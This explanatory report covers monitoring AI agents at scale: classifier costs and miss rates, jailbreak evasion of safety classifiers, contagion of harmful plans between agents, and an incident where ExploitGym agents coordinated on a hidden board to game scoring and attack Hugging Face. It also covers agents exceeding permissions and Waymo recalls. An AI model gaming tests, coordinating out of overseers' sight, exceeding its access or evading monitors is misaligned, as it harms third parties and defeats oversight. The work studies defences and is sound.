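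When harm is rare, almost every action a monitor checks is harmless, so the usefulness of an alarm depends on the false-alarm rate. In the AI example, half of the alarms would be real only if the monitors wrongly flagged about one harmless action in a million, roughly a thousandth of the rate assumed above.

Computer-security teams already work under these conditions. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied a nine-person team at an American supercomputing centre. Its network monitors raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01% were related to successful attacks. Another 49% were accurate but harmless, like a warning about outdated software that an organisation has decided to keep. Even so, the alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in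 Modern SOCs*, cites a survey in which two-thirds of security teams could not keep up with their alerts. In many organisations, nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) measured how false alarms affect people who review alerts. Volunteers at a university sorted simulated alerts about suspicious logins. For one group 50% of the alerts were false, and for the other 86%. The typical member of the second group took 40% longer, and only 33% of the alerts they passed on as dangerous were real attacks, compared with 80% for the first group. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught. That is mildly reassuring, but 86% is far below the 99.9% in the AI example, and the task took less than an hour.

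The second group needed about 21 seconds per alert. At that speed, 100,000 alerts a day would take about 74 people working eight hours each, and a million would take about 740. Judging whether an agent's payment was legitimate would probably take longer than judging a login.

### Can people approve every action?

A company could have a person approve each action instead of using alarms. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so users weren't necessarily careless.

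Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it secretly replaced one request for approval with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Auto mode*, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

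Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. But the decline within sessions suggests that repetition makes people less attentive. Users seem to look harder at bigger, less frequent decisions. They reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval.

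*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, they have to add reviewers, slow the agents down or pause the less important ones. Slowing or pausing agents limits deployment to what reviewers can check. The framework also recommends slipping known bad outputs into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

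### Two-stage checking

Software can check everything if most of the checks are very cheap. In *two-stage checking*, a cheap check sees every interaction and an expensive one sees only those that the cheap check flags. If the cheap check costs a, the expensive one costs b, and the cheap one flags a share f of interactions, the average cost per interaction is

a + fb.

The cheap check can afford many false alarms, because each one leads only to a second look.

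Anthropic has published detailed figures for its *constitutional classifiers*, which screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples it generates from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. They can stop an answer while Claude is still writing it, which makes them a form of interception.

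In the first generation, one classifier read the user's request and another read the answer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the two classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three later designs. Attackers had learned to make an answer look harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". One of the new designs therefore reads the request and the answer together. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the first generation.

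Next they put a smaller classifier in front, which used about a third as much compute and passed about 10% of traffic on to the large one. By the formula, this setup uses 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43, times as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounted for 77% of that, so most of the compute still left to save was in the first stage.

They then replaced the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average computation falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction they measured.

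| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the compute used for checking fell from 23.7% of the model's own compute to roughly 1%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The drop from 100 to 3.5 in the table is a better comparison. Two-stage checking accounts for only part of that drop, since a newer version of the large classifier by itself needed about a third as much compute as the old one.

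The evidence that the final design is also safer is weaker. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the first generation's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

If traffic doubles, the cost of checking requests and the cost of running the model both double, so an overhead of 1% stays at 1%. The classifiers also refuse requests without human review. At 100 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 50,000 refusals a day. If most of those requests are harmless, the users who made them are wrongly turned away.

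#### What the second stage lets through

A harmful action gets past two-stage checking if either check clears it, so adding a second check reduces false alarms but increases misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an early version, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 harmful actions, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

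Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, later spent two weeks attacking the classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it. Its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. If its miss rate on real attacks fell by the same proportion, the improvement would offset a 1.7-fold rise in use.

Auto mode handles most false alarms without involving the user. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually means one more attempt. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

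Where people do make the final decision, protection depends on how many harmful cases reach them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks get through the later filters. If a monitor flags 95% of attacks and the next filter discards half of those, fewer than half of all attacks reach a person.

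### Setting coverage by risk

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies should monitor most heavily where failures would do the most harm. They write that companies now choose what to monitor according to their engineering budgets. An agent that summarises meetings doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that checks loan applications, and recording every step of both would be impractically expensive.

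Thoroughly checking only irreversible actions could greatly reduce the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million *tool calls* (single uses of a tool by an agent) and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible. If the company with 100 million actions a day thoroughly checked only that share, it would make 800,000 checks a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would have 800 false alarms a day, few enough for people to read, instead of 100,000.

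These numbers still grow with use, and may grow faster than use. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that let agents act, for example by editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. Whether an action can be reversed is also only part of its risk. An agent that displays a patient's medical records changes nothing, but it may show them to the wrong person.

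A more basic objection is that people may not know in advance how risky a task is. One of Anthropic's internal agents was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it. In another case, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked for a job with a similar name and tried to delete the closest match, which could have belonged to someone else. A company that sorted tasks by risk would probably have put both tasks in the lowest category.

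Srikumar and Nguyen themselves use a version of this objection against people who would rather restrict agents than monitor them. They argue that restrictions alone assume that failures are predictable. Risk categories rest on the same assumption.

A company can reduce the problem by judging each action when the agent attempts it, rather than judging the whole task beforehand. Auto mode does this. Sending code to a team's private store is routine, but sending it to a public one is a leak, so the classifier checks the destination first. Every action that could do harm then needs at least a basic check, and the riskier ones need a more thorough one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also proposes that people review novel actions and any that the software assesses with low confidence.

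Random checks of actions classed as low-risk can reveal that the category is badly defined. By the rule of three, if more than one in 1,000 of these actions were dangerous, 3,000 checks would probably find at least one. But even a rate of one in 1,000 could mean almost 100,000 dangerous actions a day.

Exemptions from checking can also go unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off the classifiers for about 50,000 contractors. The setting stayed on from May 2025 until April 2026. It also switched off the record of flagged conversations, so anyone looking for them later had to search the raw transcripts.

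### Limits on what agents may do

An agent that has no access to the company's bank account needs no check on its payments. Unlike a monitor, such a limit doesn't let more harm through as use grows, as long as it holds.

Claude Code uses limits to reduce the number of checks. In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without a check, because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because programmers keep earlier versions and can undo the edits. The classifier checks the remaining actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. If an action can be undone, a harmful one can be found and reversed afterwards, so it doesn't have to be blocked in advance. A firm could do the same with payments by holding each one for a day before the money leaves.

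Limits on agents are already common. Anthropic estimated that up to 80% of the tool calls it studied came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. But limits also make agents less useful. An agent can work safely in a closed environment called a *sandbox*, but Anthropic describes its own as laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure it for each new ability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users often choose convenience over limits. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off.

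An agent may also try to widen its own limits. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode caught the mismatch. So a company that relies on limits still has to check every action that could change them.

Limiting an AI's tools doesn't prevent harm from what it writes. A chatbot can explain how to make a weapon without a bank account or network access, so a company that can't rely on the model to refuse has to check every answer.

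## Do failures spread from one AI agent to another?

If harmful behaviour spreads from agent to agent, the comparison with an epidemic is nearly literal, because each failure that monitors miss can lead to others. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of spread in simulations, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved something close to it on a large scale.

### A simulation of a million agents

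In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents that talked in pairs and sent each other images. Each agent ran LLaVA-1.5, an early model that can read images, and kept an album of images it had recently seen. The researchers put one specially altered image into one agent's album. An agent with this image tended to choose it for its next conversation, where the agent produced harmful text and passed the image on. The image reached nearly all million agents in 27 to 31 rounds, without further action by an attacker.

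In each round, half of the agents ask questions and the other half answer, in random pairs. Let c be the share of agents that are infected, β the chance that an infected questioner infects a healthy partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers during a round. A random pair has an infected questioner and a healthy answerer with probability c(1 − c), and there is one pair for every two agents. So

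dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

While few agents are infected, 1 − c is close to 1, and the infection grows at a rate of β/2 − γ per round. It therefore dies out if β is at most 2γ. Otherwise it settles at a share of 1 − 2γ/β of the agents, which is 75% if β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. An infected agent stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, asks questions in half of them and infects a share β of its partners, so it infects β/(2γ) others. As in an epidemic, the infection persists only if this reproduction number is above 1.

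Agents in the simulation recover without help, because an album holds a limited number of images and new ones push out the old. If recovery depends on monitors instead, γ is the share of infected agents that they find and clean in each round. If β is 0.5, γ has to be at least 0.25 to stop the spread. Monitors who don't know which agents are infected then have to check a quarter of all agents every round, or 250,000 in a population of a million, even if they recognise every infection. If the population doubles and the monitors still make 250,000 checks per round, γ falls to 0.125 and the infected share settles at half.

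Keeping the recovery rate constant requires the number of checks to grow in proportion to the number of agents, as the number of tests does when everyone is tested in an epidemic. Records of which agents had been in contact with an infected one could reduce the number of checks needed, as contact tracing does for tests.

The number of agents has much less effect on the speed of the outbreak. It doesn't appear in the equation, and the time to infect a given share of agents grows only with the logarithm of their number. Gu and colleagues calculate that, with β at 1 and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

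How fast a failure spreads depends mainly on how often agents talk to each other. An outbreak that takes thirty rounds of conversation lasts a month if they talk once a day, and half an hour if they talk once a minute. Use of Google's models was doubling every five to six months. Monitoring that grew at that pace would hardly change even during the month-long outbreak, so it would have to be large enough before the outbreak started.

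This simulation shows only that such an outbreak is possible. The researchers could tailor their image to the model, and it worked on every agent because every agent ran that model. Companies often run many copies of one model, but their agents don't usually talk to random partners without any monitoring. In 2024 Gu and colleagues knew what a defence had to achieve (β at most 2γ) but left open how to build one.

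### Checking agents before they meet

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, proposed that each agent test itself before it talks to others:

1. The agent holds several imaginary conversations with itself, playing people with different names and personalities.
2. It compares the results. A healthy agent chooses different images in different roles and says different things. An infected one keeps choosing the same image and repeating itself.
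3. If both the images and the text are too uniform, the agent cleans its album. If its behaviour has only just changed, it deletes the newest image. Otherwise it splits the album in half, tests each half, and continues in this way until it finds the harmful image.

In the main tests, 4 of 128 agents started with a harmful image. Without a defence, the infection reached every agent within 64 rounds. With the self-tests, it reached at most 7 agents (5.47%), and in most tests the agents removed every harmful image before the first conversation. An older defence, which spreads a "cure" image from agent to agent, eventually reduced the number of infected agents, but in most tests more than 94% had already caught the infection.

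Because every agent tests itself, checking grows with the number of agents. But the self-tests roughly doubled the running time, whereas Anthropic's most efficient classifiers added about 1% to the computing needed.

False alarms are also common. In a trial with 800 agents, 70% of them infected, the method wrongly flagged 6–7% of the healthy ones. At that rate, if only 1% of agents were infected, about seven in eight alarms would be false. A false alarm makes an agent lose part of its memory but takes none of a reviewer's time, so a high rate is easier to tolerate.

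A more serious limitation is that the method detects only one symptom of infection, which is that agents become repetitive. It would probably miss agents that adopt a shared harmful plan and divide up the work, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### How readily agents adopt a harmful plan

Contagion doesn't require a specially altered image. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, consider agents that take over harmful plans from each other in the course of ordinary work. They distinguish three processes:

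- *Spontaneous deviation*, which they call "accidental mutation": an agent on a legitimate task thinks of a prohibited shortcut.
- *Contagion*: another agent receives the plan and follows it.
- *Recovery*: an affected agent returns to permitted behaviour, either by correcting itself or because somebody isolates or resets it.

In the simplest version of their model, the reproduction number is

R = d × q,

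where d is the *fan-out*, the average number of agents to which an affected agent passes its plan before it recovers, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts it. If d is 4 and q is 0.2, R is 0.8. Each spontaneous deviation then leads to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 affected agents on average, including the first. If q is 0.4, R is 1.6 and the plan can keep spreading.

More agents make more decisions, so more deviations arise spontaneously. How far these spread depends on R, the average number of other agents that each affected agent goes on to affect. If R is 0.8, each spontaneous deviation leads to an average of about five affected agents, counting the first, so harm grows in proportion to use. If R is above 1, a single deviation can start an outbreak, and making spontaneous deviations ten times rarer mostly delays it.

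Deploying more agents can also raise R itself. If agents write to a page that all of them read, d grows with the number of readers. If 1% of readers adopt a plan, its R is 0.5 when it reaches 50 agents and 12 when it reaches 1,200.

Wu and colleagues built 20 test tasks to find out how readily agents adopt harmful plans. The tasks covered areas such as refunds, medical communication and software releases, and in each the agent could take one prohibited action or a safe alternative. The agent received either an ordinary task, a direct request for the prohibited action, or the unfinished work of another agent that was about to take that action. In the last case, the only new instruction was "Continue".

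| Model | Harm on ordinary tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after taking over another agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3 carried out only a fifth of the harmful requests, but it finished more than half of the harmful jobs that another agent seemed to have started. A company that tests only how a model responds to harmful requests could therefore badly underestimate q. The Qwen result is less informative because that model was a modified version with weakened safeguards and had itself written the harmful plans. Excluding Qwen, the range after exposure is 40–85%.

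These percentages come from one attempt at each of 20 tasks. A model that did no harm in 20 ordinary tasks could still have a true harm rate of up to 14%, so the experiment doesn't show that spontaneous deviations are rare.

The rates after exposure may also be higher than they would be between real agents, because the researchers put the harmful plan into the recipient's own history, with the prohibited action ready to carry out. When they cut the plan off earlier, harm fell to between 5% and 20% for GLM-5.3-flash and to zero for DeepSeek. But DeepSeek stalled or ran out of time in those runs and never completed the task safely, so the zero doesn't show that it rejected the plan.

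No agent in the experiment passed a plan on to a third agent. Wu and colleagues state that their results do not "demonstrate an autonomous cascade", meaning an outbreak that keeps itself going. They also reviewed 14 publicly documented set-ups, mostly for testing agents. In several, supposedly separate runs might affect each other, and in one they passed information between two runs. Agents can therefore have contact that nobody intends, so an operator who assumes that d is zero may be wrong.

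### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but many left messages for one another on an improvised message board. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and transcripts.

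| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI begins to launch tens of thousands of agents |
| 8 July, evening | One agent posts the first message on the main board |
| 3 hours later | 53 agents have posted messages |
| 6 hours later | 76 agents have posted messages |
| 10–11 July | OpenAI launches new batches, and many more agents join the board |
| 11 July, early morning | An agent finds a way into Hugging Face's systems, and another shares it on the board |
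| 11 July, afternoon | Over 90% of agents on the board have joined the attack, about 700 in all |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, probably because something outside ended their runs |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

About 1,200 agents used the board in this period and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The number of participants grew quickly at first, then more slowly. It rose from one agent to 53 in the first three hours, doubling about every half hour. Over the next three hours it reached 76, a doubling time of nearly six hours. At the initial pace, the board would have had about 2,800 participants by then. Growth may have slowed because agents already searching in the right place found the board quickly, and later growth depended on new launches.

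#### When the companies noticed

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the attack earlier that week. Hugging Face uses language models to sort through security data, and several signals together revealed the attack. The company knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

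According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. It connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced the incident on 21 July. That was nearly two weeks after the first message, whereas the board had gained its first 50 participants within three hours.

More checking might not have helped, because OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents using such a board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, made some repairs and resumed its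 cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

The test also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for its products. OpenAI (2026) says it left them off to measure what the models could do. In its technical report, OpenAI maintains that its production safeguards would have identified the incident as unsafe.

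METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried to.

#### Contagion or a shared cause?

The participants had much in common before they made contact. About 95% of them ran the same internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had also received a task that was impossible to solve in the permitted way. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets have this defect. METR found that these agents were usually the ones that looked for ways to cheat and so came across the board. Another agent had started a separate board about five hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board didn't know about it.

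The research model's training may have contributed too. OpenAI reports that the model was in training while agents were using an earlier message board. Because of these shared causes, many agents would probably have misbehaved even without contact.

But shared causes don't explain the events of 11 July. Early that morning, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved in attacking Hugging Face. Within hours of the first successful break-in, the figure was over 90%. METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined too. These agents had the same model and tasks as the day before, but the information on the board had changed. A fault present since launch can't explain why they changed course on the same morning.

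One agent gave both kinds of reason for continuing with something it knew was not allowed: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR also had AI software classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, though its staff did not check the results in detail. An agent could have several motives: 97 were looking for information about how ExploitGym's automatic scoring worked or for access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help the others. OpenAI had initially said that the models were looking for the solutions to the test. Whether they wanted the solutions or the scoring information, most of the agents already had a reason to cheat, and the board gave them a way to do it.

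So there was contagion on the board, but it spread differently than in the simulation. In Gu and colleagues' simulation, the image passes from one agent to the next, and each infected agent becomes a new source. On the board, a single post could reach hundreds of agents directly, much as a contaminated well can infect a whole village without anyone catching the disease from a neighbour. Many agents did repeat and extend what they had read, but METR's report doesn't estimate how many others each of them led to do the same, so nobody can calculate a reproduction number from it.

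Recovery played almost no part in ending the attack. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay away, and a few others limited what they did. Most stopped only when their runs ended or when Hugging Face shut them out.

### Could misaligned aims spread?

In July, agents picked up a method from each other for a purpose that most of them already had. Picking up a new purpose would be more serious. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in May 2026 that misalignment (having aims that conflict with those of a system's developers or users) may spread during deployment. If that is right, good results before release are not enough, because a change could begin in a few copies after release and reach others through shared files, stored memories or public posts.

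In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on the social network X, and the name became a meme. Days later, xAI explained that when users asked a newer version of Grok for its surname, it had searched the internet, found the meme and repeated it. This is a small example of behaviour passing from earlier copies of an AI to later ones through the public internet. The later copies picked up a name rather than a lasting aim, and xAI dealt with the problem by changing Grok's instructions.

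The main counter-argument is that current models are too limited for misaligned aims to spread far. Many copies of a model start each task with no memory of earlier tasks, so a new aim disappears when the session ends unless the copy records it and another copy reads and adopts it. The harmful state in Wu and colleagues' model also exists only in an agent's current context. The weights don't change, so a reset removes it.

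The July incident weakens this counter-argument. Agents kept joint projects going for days, and the founder of the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task before its own run ended. This shows that a shared plan can outlast the agents that started it. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The projects were still attempts to get passing scores on the test, so they aren't evidence that the agents' aims changed.

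Training could also make a change permanent. If a developer trains a model on tasks in which agents influence each other, and training rewards the resulting behavior, later copies will behave that way from the start. Resetting individual agents would then no longer remove a fault that first spread between them, because the model itself would have it.

### Telling contagion from a shared fault

A rise in the number or share of misbehaving agents doesn't prove that failures are spreading from one agent to another. An update that reached every copy at once could cause even a jump like the one from 20% to over 90% on 11 July.

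If a company launches copies of an agent in batches, timing can help show whether a failure spread between them or arose in each one separately. Suppose one batch starts on Monday and another on Wednesday. If a fault usually appears after six hours of work, the first batch will go wrong on Monday and the second on Wednesday. If both go wrong on Thursday morning, shortly after a certain message appeared, contact is a better explanation. The July incident looks more like spread by contact. Agents that had been on the board for different lengths of time joined the attack on the same day, and those that arrived while it was under way joined very quickly.

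Contact records allow a stronger test, because investigators can compare agents that read a message with agents that didn't. But the two groups have to be otherwise similar. Suppose 500 copies of an agent have impossible tasks and 500 have ordinary ones. Half of the copies with impossible tasks cheat, none of the others do, and a message about cheating has no effect on any of them. If 200 copies read the message, and 180 of these have impossible tasks, then 45% of readers cheat, compared with 20% of non-readers. The message looks harmful only because the copies with impossible tasks, which were already more likely to cheat, were also more likely to find it. Among those copies, 50% of both readers and non-readers cheat.

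Nobody can yet make this comparison for the July incident. The investigators selected transcripts by searching for signs of the board or the attack, so they had no comparable group of agents that had never seen the board. The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions. METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI could supply. The estimates are good enough to show which morning something happened, but are less reliable for events minutes apart.

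Investigators can also look for details that one agent may have copied from another. In an epidemic, two patients whose viruses have the same rare mutation probably belong to the same chain of infection. A shared detail is weaker evidence of spread between agents that run the same model, because they can easily produce it independently.

On the July board, two agents set up personal inboxes about five hours apart, and METR believes the second came up with the idea independently. A later agent set up its own inbox after looking at another agent's, and its reasoning shows that it was copying. Without a record of what each agent had read, the two cases would look the same. The agents themselves could be wrong about where an idea came from. The agent that founded the board concluded that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that they had got the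 idea from it.

An experiment can answer this question more reliably than records can. A company could give the same tasks to two randomly chosen groups of agents, with one group allowed to communicate and the other isolated. Contact is the cause if only the connected group misbehaves, but if both groups misbehave equally often, the cause is in the model, the instructions or the tasks. Wu and colleagues propose a fuller experiment that compares agents that are isolated, trained against harmful plans, both, or neither. They also recommend recording which agent read which message and what it did next.

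Both explanations may be right, because a tendency to follow other agents' harmful plans is itself a shared fault. Testers can therefore find it by exposing a modest number of copies to such plans, as Wu and colleagues did, no matter how many copies are in use. But to contain an outbreak that has already started, somebody or something has to find each affected agent.

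## What can be done once a fault is found?

When every copy has had the same fault since release, nobody has to search for the affected ones. If the provider runs them all on its own servers, it can replace the faulty version with an earlier one everywhere at once. It can also *patch* every copy by changing the system's weights, instructions or software, or restrict what the system may do until a patch is ready.

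Replacing a hosted model takes about the same work for a thousand copies as for a million, whereas health workers have to isolate patients one by one. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o from a product with 500 million weekly users.

### Harm during the repair

Harm continues during the repair, so if use and the fault rate stay the same, the total is

Nq × (time to discovery + time to repair).

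The refund fault misleads 100 customers a day, and a team that checks 10,000 conversations a day will probably discover it within three days. If engineers then need 30 days to repair it, the fault misleads 100 × 33 = 3,300 customers in total. With ten times as many reviewers, the team discovers it in about seven hours and the total is 3,030, only 8% fewer. If the company instead keeps the original team and halves the repair time, the total falls to 1,800.

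Extra reviewers help more when the fault is rare. The same team could need 300 days to discover a fault that does harm once in a million interactions, so shortening a 30-day repair would make little difference. Discovery and repair would take this team equally long if the fault did harm once in 100,000 interactions.

Repair time also limits what a company gains by keeping its coverage constant as use grows. At 1% coverage, the refund fault's harm before discovery stays below the same limit, but the harm during the repair grows with use:

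| Interactions per day | Harm before discovery | Harm during a 30-day repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 300 | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 300 | 30,000 |
| 100 million | 300 | 300,000 |

A company that wants to limit the total harm from each fault therefore has to repair faults faster as use grows, or stop the harm before the repair is ready. For instance, the assistant could pass every question about gift cards to a member of staff. If the company arranged this one day after discovery, the original total of 3,300 would fall to 400. But many customers who would have received a correct answer from the assistant would have to wait for a person.

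### Searching the records for earlier victims

A repair doesn't help customers the assistant has already misled. To find them, the company can search its logs, the stored records of past interactions. This resembles contact tracing, except that a log search can cover every recorded interaction. A patient may forget a meeting or not know who the stranger on the bus was. Anthropic ran a search of this kind on 481 million transcripts.

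The search is much easier once the company knows what to look for. In 33 days, the assistant has 33 million conversations, far too many to read. If one in 1,000 mentions a gift card, a text search narrows them to 33,000, which the team can read in just over three days.

The company can search only the conversations it has kept. If it deletes them after 30 days and discovers a fault after 90, it cannot find two-thirds of the victims. Some business customers insist that the provider store nothing, and European law forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than their purposes require. Longer storage would make these searches more complete, but it would also expose more people if the logs leaked, and many conversations are about health, money or family. Removing names from the logs reduces that risk, but the company may then learn that the assistant misled someone and be unable to warn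 them.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, a self-driving taxi company, has had to disclose its repairs of several faults shared by its cars, because American carmakers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo owns all its cars, so it can update their software without asking anyone to visit a dealer.

| Fault | Vehicles | How it came to light | Response | Result |
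|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit gates and chains | 1,212 | Collisions from December 2022; Waymo's own reviews; a federal inquiry | New software in the whole fleet by 26 December 2024 | Collisions much less likely, according to Waymo |
| Drove on while a school bus was still stopped | 3,067 | Waymo's monitoring on 22 September 2025; a media report | New software in the whole fleet by 17 November 2025 | Most of the incidents known to NHTSA came later |
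| Slowed but didn't stop for floodwater | 3,791 | One car entered a flood on 20 April 2026 | Restrictions the same day, with a final repair still to come | Another car got stuck a month later |
| Drove into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Six incidents in April 2026 and seven in May | Freeway restrictions, then new software in the whole fleet by 29 June 2026 | Eleven similar incidents in October and November |

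Finding a repair that worked was harder than installing it, and larger fleets did not take longer to update. Waymo took 49 days to install the repair for gates and chains in 1,212 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025), 12 days to update 3,067 vehicles for the school-bus fault (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), and 13 days to update 3,871 for the freeway fault (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The recall reports contain Waymo's own account.

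The school-bus fault came from an update that most of Waymo's fleet received in mid-September 2025, which changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses, and after the update a car that had stopped for a school bus could be classed as in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case about a week later, but engineers identified the behaviour only in October, while investigating a rise in such events. The company decided on a repair on 30 October and finished installing it eight weeks after the first case. Catching that case sooner would have saved a week at most, but recognising sooner that it was part of a pattern might have saved more.

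Whether the repair worked is still in dispute. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations. Five of them came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the repair yet, since installation took until 17 November. That delay can't explain two incidents in January 2026, which the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining.

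In November 2026, NHTSA said most of the Waymo school bus incidents it knew of had happened after the software repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency is reviewing whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not reached a conclusion. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

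The freeway repairs failed more clearly. After its cars drove past closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and resumed it in late June with new software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another update on 6 November, but three days later three cars entered lanes closed for construction, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

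California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet, by then 4,488 vehicles, without a repair ready. Waymo said nobody was hurt in these incidents.

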